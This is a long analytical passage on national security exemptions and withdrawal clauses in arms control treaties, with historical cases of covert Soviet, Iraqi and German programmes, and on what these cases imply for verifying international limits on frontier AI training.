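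Negotiators narrowed the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions before they closed it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons but left peaceful explosions to a later agreement. To keep either side from testing a larger weapon and calling it a peaceful explosion, the two states agreed in 1976 to apply the same limit to individual peaceful explosions and to admit each other's observers to some of the larger group explosions.

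The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 removed the exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. Its parties undertake not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", so no one has to establish what an explosion was for. China argued for an exception for peaceful explosions until the last months of the talks. It settled for a clause that lets a future review conference consider the subject, but only by consensus, and any change would still need an amendment. Governments gave up little by accepting the ban, because the US Project Plowshare had ended in the 1970s, the last Soviet peaceful explosion took place in 1988, and no government had a large industry to protect.

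The ban that replaced the exemption still lacks full legal effect because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force. All 44 states that the treaty lists by name must ratify it first, and nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A worldwide network of sensors already operates and has detected all six North Korean tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

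### Military emissions under Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, but a decision adopted alongside it left two kinds of military emissions out of the national totals that counted towards those limits. One came from fuel for international flights and voyages, an exclusion that also applied to civilian traffic. The other came from "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations". American negotiators had sought this protection at the Pentagon's request, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

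The military exemption was only partial, though people often describe it as complete. A country still had to count the fuel its army burned at home, but the reporting rules let it merge sensitive figures into broader categories. An outsider could then see a total but not the armed forces' share of it.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 contains no military exemption. Each party sets its own target and decides what it covers, so a government may include all of its armed forces' emissions. However, the reporting rules still treat international transport and multilateral operations separately and protect confidential data. Expert reviewers can question a country's report, but they can't inspect its air bases to measure fuel use.

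### Withdrawal

A state that has no exemption under a treaty can usually withdraw from it. The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention all allow a party to withdraw if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must explain those events and give three months' notice, or 90 days under the chemical convention. No court reviews the decision. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It did so in 2003, and some parties dispute whether it followed the procedure.

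The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Article 20 lets a party withdraw after six months' notice, with a full explanation of its reasons. Unusually, if the party is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to prevent a state from giving up mines in peacetime and taking them back as soon as it wanted to use them.

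Five NATO members have now left the convention banning anti-personnel mines. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal, saying that the military threat to states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland announced in April that it also intended to leave. The withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February for Poland. Russia never joined the convention and has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, so these governments had been observing a ban that did not apply to the neighbour they feared.

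Ukraine was also a party, but the restriction on wartime withdrawal meant it could not lawfully leave during the war. In July 2025 it notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation for the duration of the war. The convention has no provision for suspension, and several parties objected. Ukraine's defenders can appeal to the general law of treaties, which in rare cases excuses a state after a fundamental change of circumstances, but that argument is difficult to make about a convention drafted with war in mind. Ukraine's position is easy to understand, but its suspension shows that the clause can make a departure unlawful without preventing it.

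The five departures were lawful and public, and other states had six months to prepare for them, so they did less damage to trust than a hidden stockpile would have done. They also showed that these states would abandon a promise made "under any circumstances" when their circumstances changed. A treaty on frontier AI would probably need a withdrawal clause to attract major powers. The length of the notice period would then matter, because three months could be too short for other states to respond before a new training run was complete.

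The table sets out how each of these exemptions works and what became of it.

| Treaty | Exemption | Who decides on its use | Who can check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Agents for protective and other peaceful purposes | Each party | No inspectorate; complaints go to the UN Security Council | Kept |
| NPT safeguards agreements, paragraph 14 | Material for naval propulsion and other military uses that the treaty does not ban | The state, after agreeing on an arrangement with the IAEA | The IAEA, within limits still under negotiation | Kept; first arrangements pending |
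| US Additional Protocol | Activities of direct national security significance | The United States alone | Nobody outside the US government | Kept |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | President's power to refuse an inspection, found only in US law | The US president | International inspectors, unless the president refuses | Kept; apparently unused |
| NPT and later test treaties | Peaceful nuclear explosions | The state carrying out the explosion | Observers at some large explosions under the 1976 treaty | Narrowed in 1976; removed in the 1996 test ban, which is not in force |
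| Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | Emissions from multilateral military operations | The reporting government, under common rules | Expert reviewers of national reports | Narrowed; separate reporting remains |
| Mine Ban Convention | Withdrawal after six months, delayed during armed conflict | The departing state | Other parties, which receive the notice and reasons | Kept; five states left in 2025 and 2026 |

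## Covert state programmes under treaties

A state can withdraw from a treaty openly, as five NATO members did from the mine ban. Other governments have stayed in treaties and secretly broken them. Historians know three of these covert programmes in some detail: Soviet biological weapons after 1972, Iraqi nuclear weapons before 1991 and German rearmament in the 1920s. All three lasted for years, although inspection rights differed. Nobody had the right to inspect Soviet laboratories, inspectors in Iraq checked only what the government declared, and inspectors in Germany could go anywhere in the country.

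### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the treaty entered into force in March 1975. Britain's original draft would have banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site inspections. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the final text, which Washington and Moscow negotiated, contained neither provision. A state could therefore study dangerous germs without breaking the treaty.

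When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leaders had already decided to enlarge a weapons programme that dated from the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces this decision mainly to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew that Soviet genetics lagged far behind the West and saw that military money could help it catch up. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing programme, which some of his colleagues thought nuclear weapons had made pointless, and genetic engineering gave him a reason to expand it.

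In 1971 a top-secret Soviet edict gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat, outwardly a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. The cover worked well because it was partly true. According to the Federation of American Scientists, about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave biologists many legitimate reasons to grow bacteria. Officials needed a special clearance to learn about the weapons. Zilinskas says the state classified the weapons work even more highly than its nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal.

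Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start producing thousands of tons of germs within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. Its bombers could have reached Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the continental United States.

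Estimates of the Soviet biological weapons programme's staff vary widely. FAS gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in a network of military and civilian laboratories, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, gives 65,000. That figure includes support staff at many civilian agencies, which may explain part of the difference.

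Many of these people believed the United States was doing the same, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969 and journalists had watched the army dispose of its germs and munitions. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured American laboratories that were being converted to cancer research and complained that the visit was superficial. Former Soviet scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the KGB had briefed them on a continuing American programme, which Washington had supposedly moved to universities and private companies.

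After Nixon renounced biological weapons, the FBI and the army used a double agent until 1971 to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports two historians' view that Soviet officials appear to have made more anthrax because of false beliefs about American production. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Both could be right, since the deception might have led a state that had already decided to cheat to produce more.

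### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and Yeltsin

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and they repeated this explanation when the US embassy asked about the outbreak in March 1980. The state news agency TASS then published an article, "A Germ of Lying", that accused Washington of stirring up the arms race, according to the National Security Archive. Contaminated meat was a possible cause, because anthrax was endemic in the region and people can catch it from meat. US intelligence analysts rejected the explanation, but they could not visit the city's military laboratory to prove their case.

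*The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), by a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson, mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the military site to the edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, which is what one would expect if spores had escaped into the air, and is very hard to explain by the sale of bad meat. Zilinskas adds that after the accident Soviet officials closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

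Western governments learned far more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major weapons institute, defected to Britain. (Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March.) In March 1990 the United States and Britain formally asked Moscow to end the programme. Their leaders and diplomats raised it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Leitenberg points out that the military habitually lied to Gorbachev too, and that he was losing control of the country.

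Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992, under American pressure, and in April he decreed an end to offensive research. He left in place the officials who had run the programme. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, left for the United States later that year and confirmed that the programme had been massive and that parts of it survived. Russia agreed to let foreigners visit its sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. In 2014 three Defence Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet work was purely defensive, which would have made it permissible under the convention.

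### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 as a state without nuclear weapons, so it had to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, because it believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) estimates that Iraq spent $5 billion to $10 billion over the next ten years and employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

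Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was one the United States had developed for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. A machine sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than the heavier uranium-238, so the two can be collected separately. The process uses a lot of electricity, which Iraq had plenty of, and parts that any research laboratory could buy. Iraq ordered the largest pieces of iron from Europe in a rough form that would not raise suspicion and finished them at home.

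After developing the separators at Tuwaitha, Iraq began to install them at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and started building a duplicate plant at Ash Sharqat. At full capacity, Tarmiya would have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. But only 8 of its planned 70 separators were running when the Gulf War began in January 1991. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, thinks Iraq could not have made its first 15 kilograms before 1992, and perhaps not until 1993 or later.

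IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha twice a year throughout this period. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store as the facilities they checked. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. The inspectors' task was to confirm that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there, and it was. Iraq was developing its enrichment machines in other buildings at the same site.

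The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but it had never carried one out anywhere. Davis and Kay found no record that any treaty member had requested one in Iraq or supplied evidence to support one. The agency's directors also had a policy against working with intelligence services. The press had speculated for years about secret work, but the inspectors had no firm information. Western intelligence agencies also failed to detect it, because hardly anyone expected a state to enrich uranium by such an old-fashioned method.

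In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute, who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, blames the whole international community for designing a system that did not look for deception. That is fairer than blaming the inspectors, who did what their mandate required. Their reports were accurate about the declared material, but governments took them as reassurance about the whole country.

Iraq also had a faster plan that used its declared material. After it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its leaders ordered scientists to take the highly enriched uranium out of the inspected reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months, about the time between regular inspections. The project was several months behind schedule when Allied bombing stopped it.

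### How inspectors found it

Inspectors gained much stronger powers after Iraq's defeat, when the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare all its weapons programmes and open any site to them. Iraq's declaration of April 1991 left out the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. When the first team arrived in May, it found that Iraqis had stripped the bombed buildings at Tuwaitha and scattered rubble to hide what had been inside. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed an electricity supply far too large for one.

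A defector then described the enrichment project. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large metal discs, which were magnets for the separators. On 28 June inspectors arrived without warning at a military camp near Fallujah, where guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of about 100 trucks leaving at the back. Others drove around the camp and photographed the equipment while Iraqi security men fired at them.

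On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. It still denied that it had tried to make weapons, until inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that September and refused to give them up during a stand-off of several days in a car park. Iraq's fastest route to a bomb was a plan to use the reactor fuel, which came to light only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left the country. The inspectors had taken more than four years to learn of the plan, despite having exceptional access.

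### German rearmament

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft, submarines and chemical weapons. The Allies dictated these terms and enforced them through an Inter-Allied Military Control Commission. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) describes the commission's powers as access "anytime, anywhere", with no right of refusal. About 400 officers, supported by 1,000 staff, carried out 33,381 control missions between 1919 and 1927. The commission also paid informers up to 2.5 percent of the value of hidden weapons they helped to find.

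Much of the disarmament worked. By spring 1922 Germany had destroyed nearly 6 million rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns. But the Germans hated the commission and often obstructed it. Its officers found 600 hidden gun barrels at one factory in Saxony, and crowds stoned their cars in two Bavarian towns in 1924. After France and Belgium had occupied the Ruhr, a general inspection of more than 2,000 visits found that Germany had complied with the disarmament terms in 95 percent of cases.

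The commission could inspect any place in Germany, but not in the Soviet Union, so the German army took much of its forbidden work there. War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* counts four secret German bases on Soviet territory. A flying school opened in 1925 at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, and trained German pilots on Dutch Fokker fighters that the German army had ordered in 1923. Other Germans worked on tanks at Kazan and on poison gas near Saratov. In return, the Soviet army got German technology and military knowledge. An AI agreement that opened every data centre on a state's territory would have a similar gap if the state could train its models on chips in another country.

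German officers did not tell their civilian leaders how far this cooperation went, but much of it leaked. In June 1925 the Allies published the commission's findings. *Arms in Germany* (Auckland Star, 1925) reports that the findings accused Germany of obstruction and of secretly keeping surplus weapons. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian*, using information from German Social Democrats, reported that the army had produced aircraft, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them to Germany. A speaker then made the allegations in the German parliament, and the Soviet government confirmed them.

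The Allies withdrew the commission anyway, and its mandate ended on 1 February 1927. They left the League of Nations a right to investigate, but the military experts who stayed could not inspect sites. The school at Lipetsk operated until 1933. By 1936 Germany had openly discarded the treaty's military limits and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland.

The Allies had reasons for letting this happen. In December 1925 Germany had signed the Locarno Pact, which settled its western borders, and a British member of the commission later described the withdrawal as a concession made to secure that agreement. Britain and France had also disagreed for years about how to punish violations. France favoured occupying territory, while Britain preferred negotiation. An Allied ultimatum in 1921 sped up disarmament, but when French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations,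 the Germans stopped cooperating and inspections ceased for almost two years. A change in the commission's voting rules in 1923 gave the British a veto over its activities.

How much the violations mattered is also debatable. Tanner points out that even with all its illegally trained soldiers, Germany could not have matched the French army of the time, and had no heavy weapons. He is more worried about its secret research and testing, which kept the arms industry up to date. The figure of 95 percent does not capture this, because a count of destroyed rifles does not show whether engineers are learning to build better aircraft in another country. But the main failure was in enforcement rather than detection. The Allies knew that Germany was cheating and judged that acting on this knowledge was not worth the consequences.

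### The false judgement of 2002 and 2003

Analysts later made the opposite error about Iraq and overestimated its weapons programmes. By the late 1990s, inspectors had dismantled the nuclear programme and had a consistent account of its history. They left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return for almost four years. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Some independent experts were also worried. In a revision that month, Albright wrote that the absence of inspectors raised "deep concern" that Iraq was making "steady progress" towards a bomb, though he noted that no evidence had emerged that Iraq had bought the material abroad.

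Inspectors went back in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme. He asked for more time to finish the investigation. The UN team for chemical and biological weapons had found no active programme either, but it could not account for some of Iraq's old stocks. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. The American-led search that followed found no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme. Its first leader, David Kay, who had led inspection teams in Iraq in 1991, said, "We were all wrong."

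The inspectors' nuclear assessment had been right. Baute attributes the governments' mistake partly to the four years without inspections, when analysts had to rely on satellite images, attempted purchases and defectors' stories that nobody could check. Iraq had also made an honest account harder to believe by secretly destroying equipment and documents without inspectors present in summer 1991, and by lying to inspectors for years. An analyst in 2002 who remembered the convoy at Fallujah had good reason to doubt Iraqi denials, but that was not evidence of a new programme.

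Soviet officials had made a similar mistake about the United States 30 years earlier. They knew that it had recently had a biological weapons programme, did not believe that the programme had stopped, and took the lack of visible weapons work as a sign of better concealment. In Iraq, though, inspectors were in the country and reporting what they found. More time might have made their conclusions firmer, but it probably would not have prevented the war, since the governments that chose to invade had already heard the main finding.

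### The cases compared

| Case | When | What inspectors could see | What revealed the truth | What other governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | In breach of the convention from 1975 until at least 1992 | Nothing until 1991 | Anthrax deaths in 1979 raised suspicion; defectors gave details from 1989 | Protested, mostly in private, until Yeltsin's admission |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Early 1980s to 1991 | Declared material, at about a quarter of the Tuwaitha site | Defeat in war, a defector and surprise inspections | Ordered the programme's destruction through the UN |
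| German rearmament | From about 1920; open by the mid-1930s | Any place in Germany until 1927, but no Soviet sites | Inspectors' discoveries, informers and a newspaper report | Withdrew the inspectors |
| Supposed Iraqi programmes | 2002 to 2003 | Any place in Iraq from November 2002 | Inspections, then a search after the invasion | Some invaded before the inspectors had finished |

### Did exemptions cause the violations?

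Soviet leaders decided to expand the programme before the convention existed, because of rivalry with the United States, scientific ambition and a general's wish to save his organisation, so the exemption for protective and peaceful work did not cause the violation. The exemption did help to hide the offensive work, which Zilinskas describes as going on alongside defensive research, often in the same institutes. It may also have helped to keep the programme going, because the KGB could point to lawful American research on dangerous germs as proof of a secret weapons effort.

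A right of inspection would have made more difference than a stricter treaty text. Plants that could make thousands of tons of germs were already hard to justify under the purpose test in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and they stayed hidden because outsiders could not enter them.

An exemption played a small part in Iraq's nuclear programme. The IAEA had agreed to exempt some reactor fuel from safeguards, and Davis and Kay report that Iraq secretly extracted about 3 grams of plutonium from it. Iraq made another 3 grams from fuel it had no permission to use in this way. A bomb needs several kilograms, so the experiment mattered mainly as practice. The enrichment programme did not depend on any exemption. Iraq had a duty to report it but did not, and inspectors missed it because their routine work covered only what Iraq had declared.

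The German case gives the best reason to think that an exemption can help cause a violation. The Versailles Treaty disarmed Germany while leaving the victors free to arm, although it presented German disarmament as a first step towards general limits, which never came. Tanner thinks this failure did more than the treaty's harsh terms to prevent a stable peace, and he argues that German leaders felt as insecure as the French. German leaders could tell themselves and the public that they were breaking a rule nobody else had to follow.

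But the timing weakens this argument. General Hans von Seeckt was planning illegal rearmament as early as 1920, long before anyone could know that the other powers would not disarm. German nationalists also wanted to reverse the defeat, and equal limits might not have satisfied them. The victors' freedom to arm probably did less to start German rearmament than to make it acceptable, in Germany and later in Britain.

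### What the record leaves out

We cannot estimate how often states cheat from the Soviet, Iraqi and German cases, because all three came to light only through unusual events. The Soviet Union collapsed and its scientists began to talk. Iraq lost a war and had to admit inspectors on the victors' terms. Germany also lost a war, and it had an opposition party willing to expose its army. A powerful state that kept its archives closed and its scientists at home could have run a similar programme without anyone finding out. Large programmes are probably over-represented too, since a project with tens of thousands of workers is harder to hide than one with 50.

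The record also leaves out programmes that a treaty prevented. Baute believes the inspections in Iraq deterred banned work on a significant scale, but he admits deterrence is difficult to measure. A government that considers a weapon and decides against it leaves little evidence, and that evidence can be hard to interpret. Sweden studied nuclear weapons for about two decades and dropped the idea around the time it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. The treaty may have contributed to the decision, but so did the cost of a bomb and American pressure.

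## Do exemptions make a restriction less credible?

The Soviet, Iraqi and German programmes show that a state can use exemptions to help hide a violation, but three cases cannot settle whether exemptions weaken limits in general. Critics of national security exemptions also have an argument about incentives, which runs as follows:

1. A limit on a dangerous capability works only if it covers those able to build it.
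2. States and their contractors are among those able to build it.
3. Outsiders cannot tell exempt work from prohibited work.
4. Rivals who cannot tell will prepare for the worst.

If all of this is true, a limit that exempts the state will not restrain the state's rivals.

### Who a limit has to cover

Many laws work well while exempting the state. Most countries ban private citizens from owning machine guns but give them to soldiers. The army's guns don't make the ban pointless, because its purpose is to disarm criminals. Similarly, a law that requires developers to stop their models from helping amateurs produce nerve gas can succeed even if a defence laboratory has a model without that safeguard.

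The exemption is still a problem if the state's work leaks. In 2017, hackers published EternalBlue, a tool the NSA had secretly developed for breaking into Windows computers. Within weeks, other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to hospitals and companies around the world. Thieves can copy model weights too, so even a rule aimed only at private misuse has to require the state to guard its models.

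A single exempt laboratory can defeat a limit on AI development. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) considers it feasible for a country to regulate how people use AI within its borders. He distinguishes such rules from limits on what anyone may develop, which no country can impose on the world alone, and he thinks much of the debate confuses the two.

States are less obviously able to build frontier AI than nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes armed forces as increasingly reliant on publicly available models, cloud computing and research staff. Any limit on these suppliers also affects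 the states that rely on them. For example, if no company may train a model with more than a set amount of compute, an army that buys all its models cannot have one that exceeds that amount.

But the exemption itself can end this dependence. Suppose a law caps commercial training runs but exempts defence work, no matter who does it. A company that has reached the cap could do its next run under a defence contract, with the same engineers and chips. The state would gain a model it could not have built alone, and the company would learn things it could use in its civilian products. Dependence on suppliers also does little to stop an army from retraining a finished model for attack.

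### Telling exempt work from banned work

Political scientists who compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons found that two properties affect whether an arms control agreement is feasible. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might learn.

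| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft and artillery: agreements relied on each side's own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: agreements needed intrusive inspections, which states could tolerate | Satellites since about 1970, drones and cyber weapons: no lasting limits on the weapons themselves |

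Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to distinguish over time. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed largely because Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and left from well-known sites. American analysts could tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

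Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. One difficulty was that spacecraft could dock with one another, and the same manoeuvre could be used to repair a satellite or sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, and the Americans found no way to prove that it was harmless.

The same researchers expect AI to be both hard to distinguish and widely used, which would make limits on the technology itself close to impossible. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead, although violations would then become visible only after the damage. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) proposes a ratio to describe how closely civilian and military models are linked. It is the percentage gain in military capability divided by the percentage gain in civilian capability that led to it. If a 10 percent improvement in a model's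 civilian engineering makes it 9 percent better at weapons engineering, the ratio is 0.9. A ratio near 1 means that the two uses are hard to separate. There is no agreed way to measure either percentage, so the ratio works better as a definition than as a test.

Koonin argues that an outsider cannot tell the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from weather forecasting. That is plausible for a model of that size, but the largest training runs need enormous data centres and power supplies, which are hard to hide. The purpose of a run is much harder to observe than its scale. A limit on the size of all training runs can be checked without knowing what any run is for. If defensive runs are exempt, a rival who detects a very large run must also work out its purpose. If the rule excludes all military work, the rival already knows that the limit does not apply to the other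 side's armed forces.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest compute limits that apply only to military AI, the reverse of a national security exemption. They think compute may be a better guide to risk in military systems than in AI generally, though they present this as a hypothesis to test. Their proposal would spare hospitals and start-ups, but it has a similar gap, because an army could wait for a civilian company to train a large model and then adopt it.

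### How rivals respond to doubt

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that American and Chinese lawmakers appear to be backing away from ambitious AI rules because neither government wants to fall behind. It argues that effective verification would give states more confidence that others will not exploit their caution. Belfield outlines a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, accepts that adversaries could feel threatened by it, and suggests making it the main site for arms control monitoring.

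But doubt does not always lead states to prepare for the worst. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept nearly all their members for half a century despite their exemptions. NIPP, an American research institute sceptical of arms control, complains (2026) that the United States keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, even good evidence of cheating often fails to provoke the response that critics of exemptions expect from mere uncertainty.

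But a treaty can survive without restraining anyone. Most parties to the Biological Weapons Convention never wanted biological weapons, so they would probably have done without them anyway. The Soviet Union wanted them, distrusted the United States, and kept building them after joining the treaty. Frontier AI looks more like the Soviet case, because the states that matter most want the capability and can afford it.

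Closing the exemption might not persuade a rival to hold back either. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce one. A state determined to lead in AI would prepare for the worst no matter what its rival's law exempted.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this kind of competition is self-defeating. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, and concludes that no lead lasts long enough to justify giving up safeguards. He is writing about deregulation in general, but the argument also applies to a government that exempts its own laboratories to stay ahead. A defence ministry could reply that a lead of a few months is still valuable if it lets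 engineers repair their networks before an adversary can attack them. That would justify a short head start for defensive work, but not a permanent exclusion.

### No exemption, no agreement

Defenders of exemptions reply that governments would often refuse to sign agreements without them. Schill and Briese's "safety valve" is one version of this argument. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) gives a mathematical version for escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend a commitment without breaking the agreement.

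In the model, two governments agree to keep tariffs low without knowing how much pressure for protection they will face later. In each period, a government learns how strong the pressure at home is and can then keep its tariffs low, raise them under the escape clause and pay a penalty fixed in advance, or break the agreement.

How well the clause works depends on the penalty for using it. If the penalty is very low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure will prefer to break the agreement, and such pressure will come sooner or later. A moderate penalty lets the agreement survive those periods. The clause also makes an agreement easier to reach, because neither government has to fear that a bad bargain will bind it forever.

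Trade practice fits the model fairly well. Governments invoked the main escape clause in the GATT, which required them to compensate exporters or face retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which carried no such penalty, more than 2,000 times between 1970 and when Rosendorff and Milner wrote.

This argument works well for derogations but poorly for scope exclusions. A government uses an escape clause openly, for a limited time, and accepts a penalty that the other parties can verify. A scope exclusion is permanent and carries no penalty, and the state can use it in secret. In the model, governments constantly use exemptions that carry no penalty. Exemptions are also harder to reverse in AI than in trade. A government can lower a tariff again, but after a training run conducted under an exemption, its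 engineers keep what they learned and usually the model as well.

Rosendorff and Milner observe that arms control treaties have mostly lacked escape clauses. The US–Soviet missile treaties they mention had expiry dates or let a party withdraw, but did not allow a temporary departure. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer domestic surprises in arms control than in trade, partly because the armed forces, the group most affected, often take part in the negotiations.

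AI may be closer to trade in this respect. Koonin expects doctors, farmers and software developers to press governments to abandon any limit that holds back useful technology. A limit might then need some flexibility to remain in place, but these groups would mostly want exceptions for civilian work, so an exemption for intelligence agencies would not satisfy them.

### What inspection costs an honest state

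A state may want to keep inspectors out even if it intends to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn where the state's other weapons are and how to destroy them. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to reassure the other side without exposing what an enemy could attack.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects secret arming in a given period. A deal with inspections is possible only if

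τ_min ≤ τ_max

where τ_min is the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating, and τ_max is the highest level at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. To take invented numbers, suppose that deterring a violation requires a 50 percent chance of detection. If the inspected state can safely allow monitoring up to 70 percent, the two can make a deal. If it can safely allow only 30 percent, they cannot, even if both would be better off without the arms race.

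Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make the monitoring as strict as necessary. States can also avoid exposing other military secrets when intelligence gathered from outside is good enough. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile limits of 1972, whereas the comparison of 24 technologies gives more weight to changes in the rockets themselves.

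In Iraq after the Gulf War, the security office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain resisted having its forces inspected because the Admiralty worried that inspections would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

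This reasoning supports limits on inspection rather than exemptions from the rule itself. Coe and Vaynman use the example of the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. It provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, on their account, not of military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the high explosives needed for a bomb. Iran's promise not to develop a bomb still applied at those bases. They reply to critics of this gap that Iran might have rejected a deal that gave foreigners easy access to potential targets, and that imperfect monitoring can be enough.

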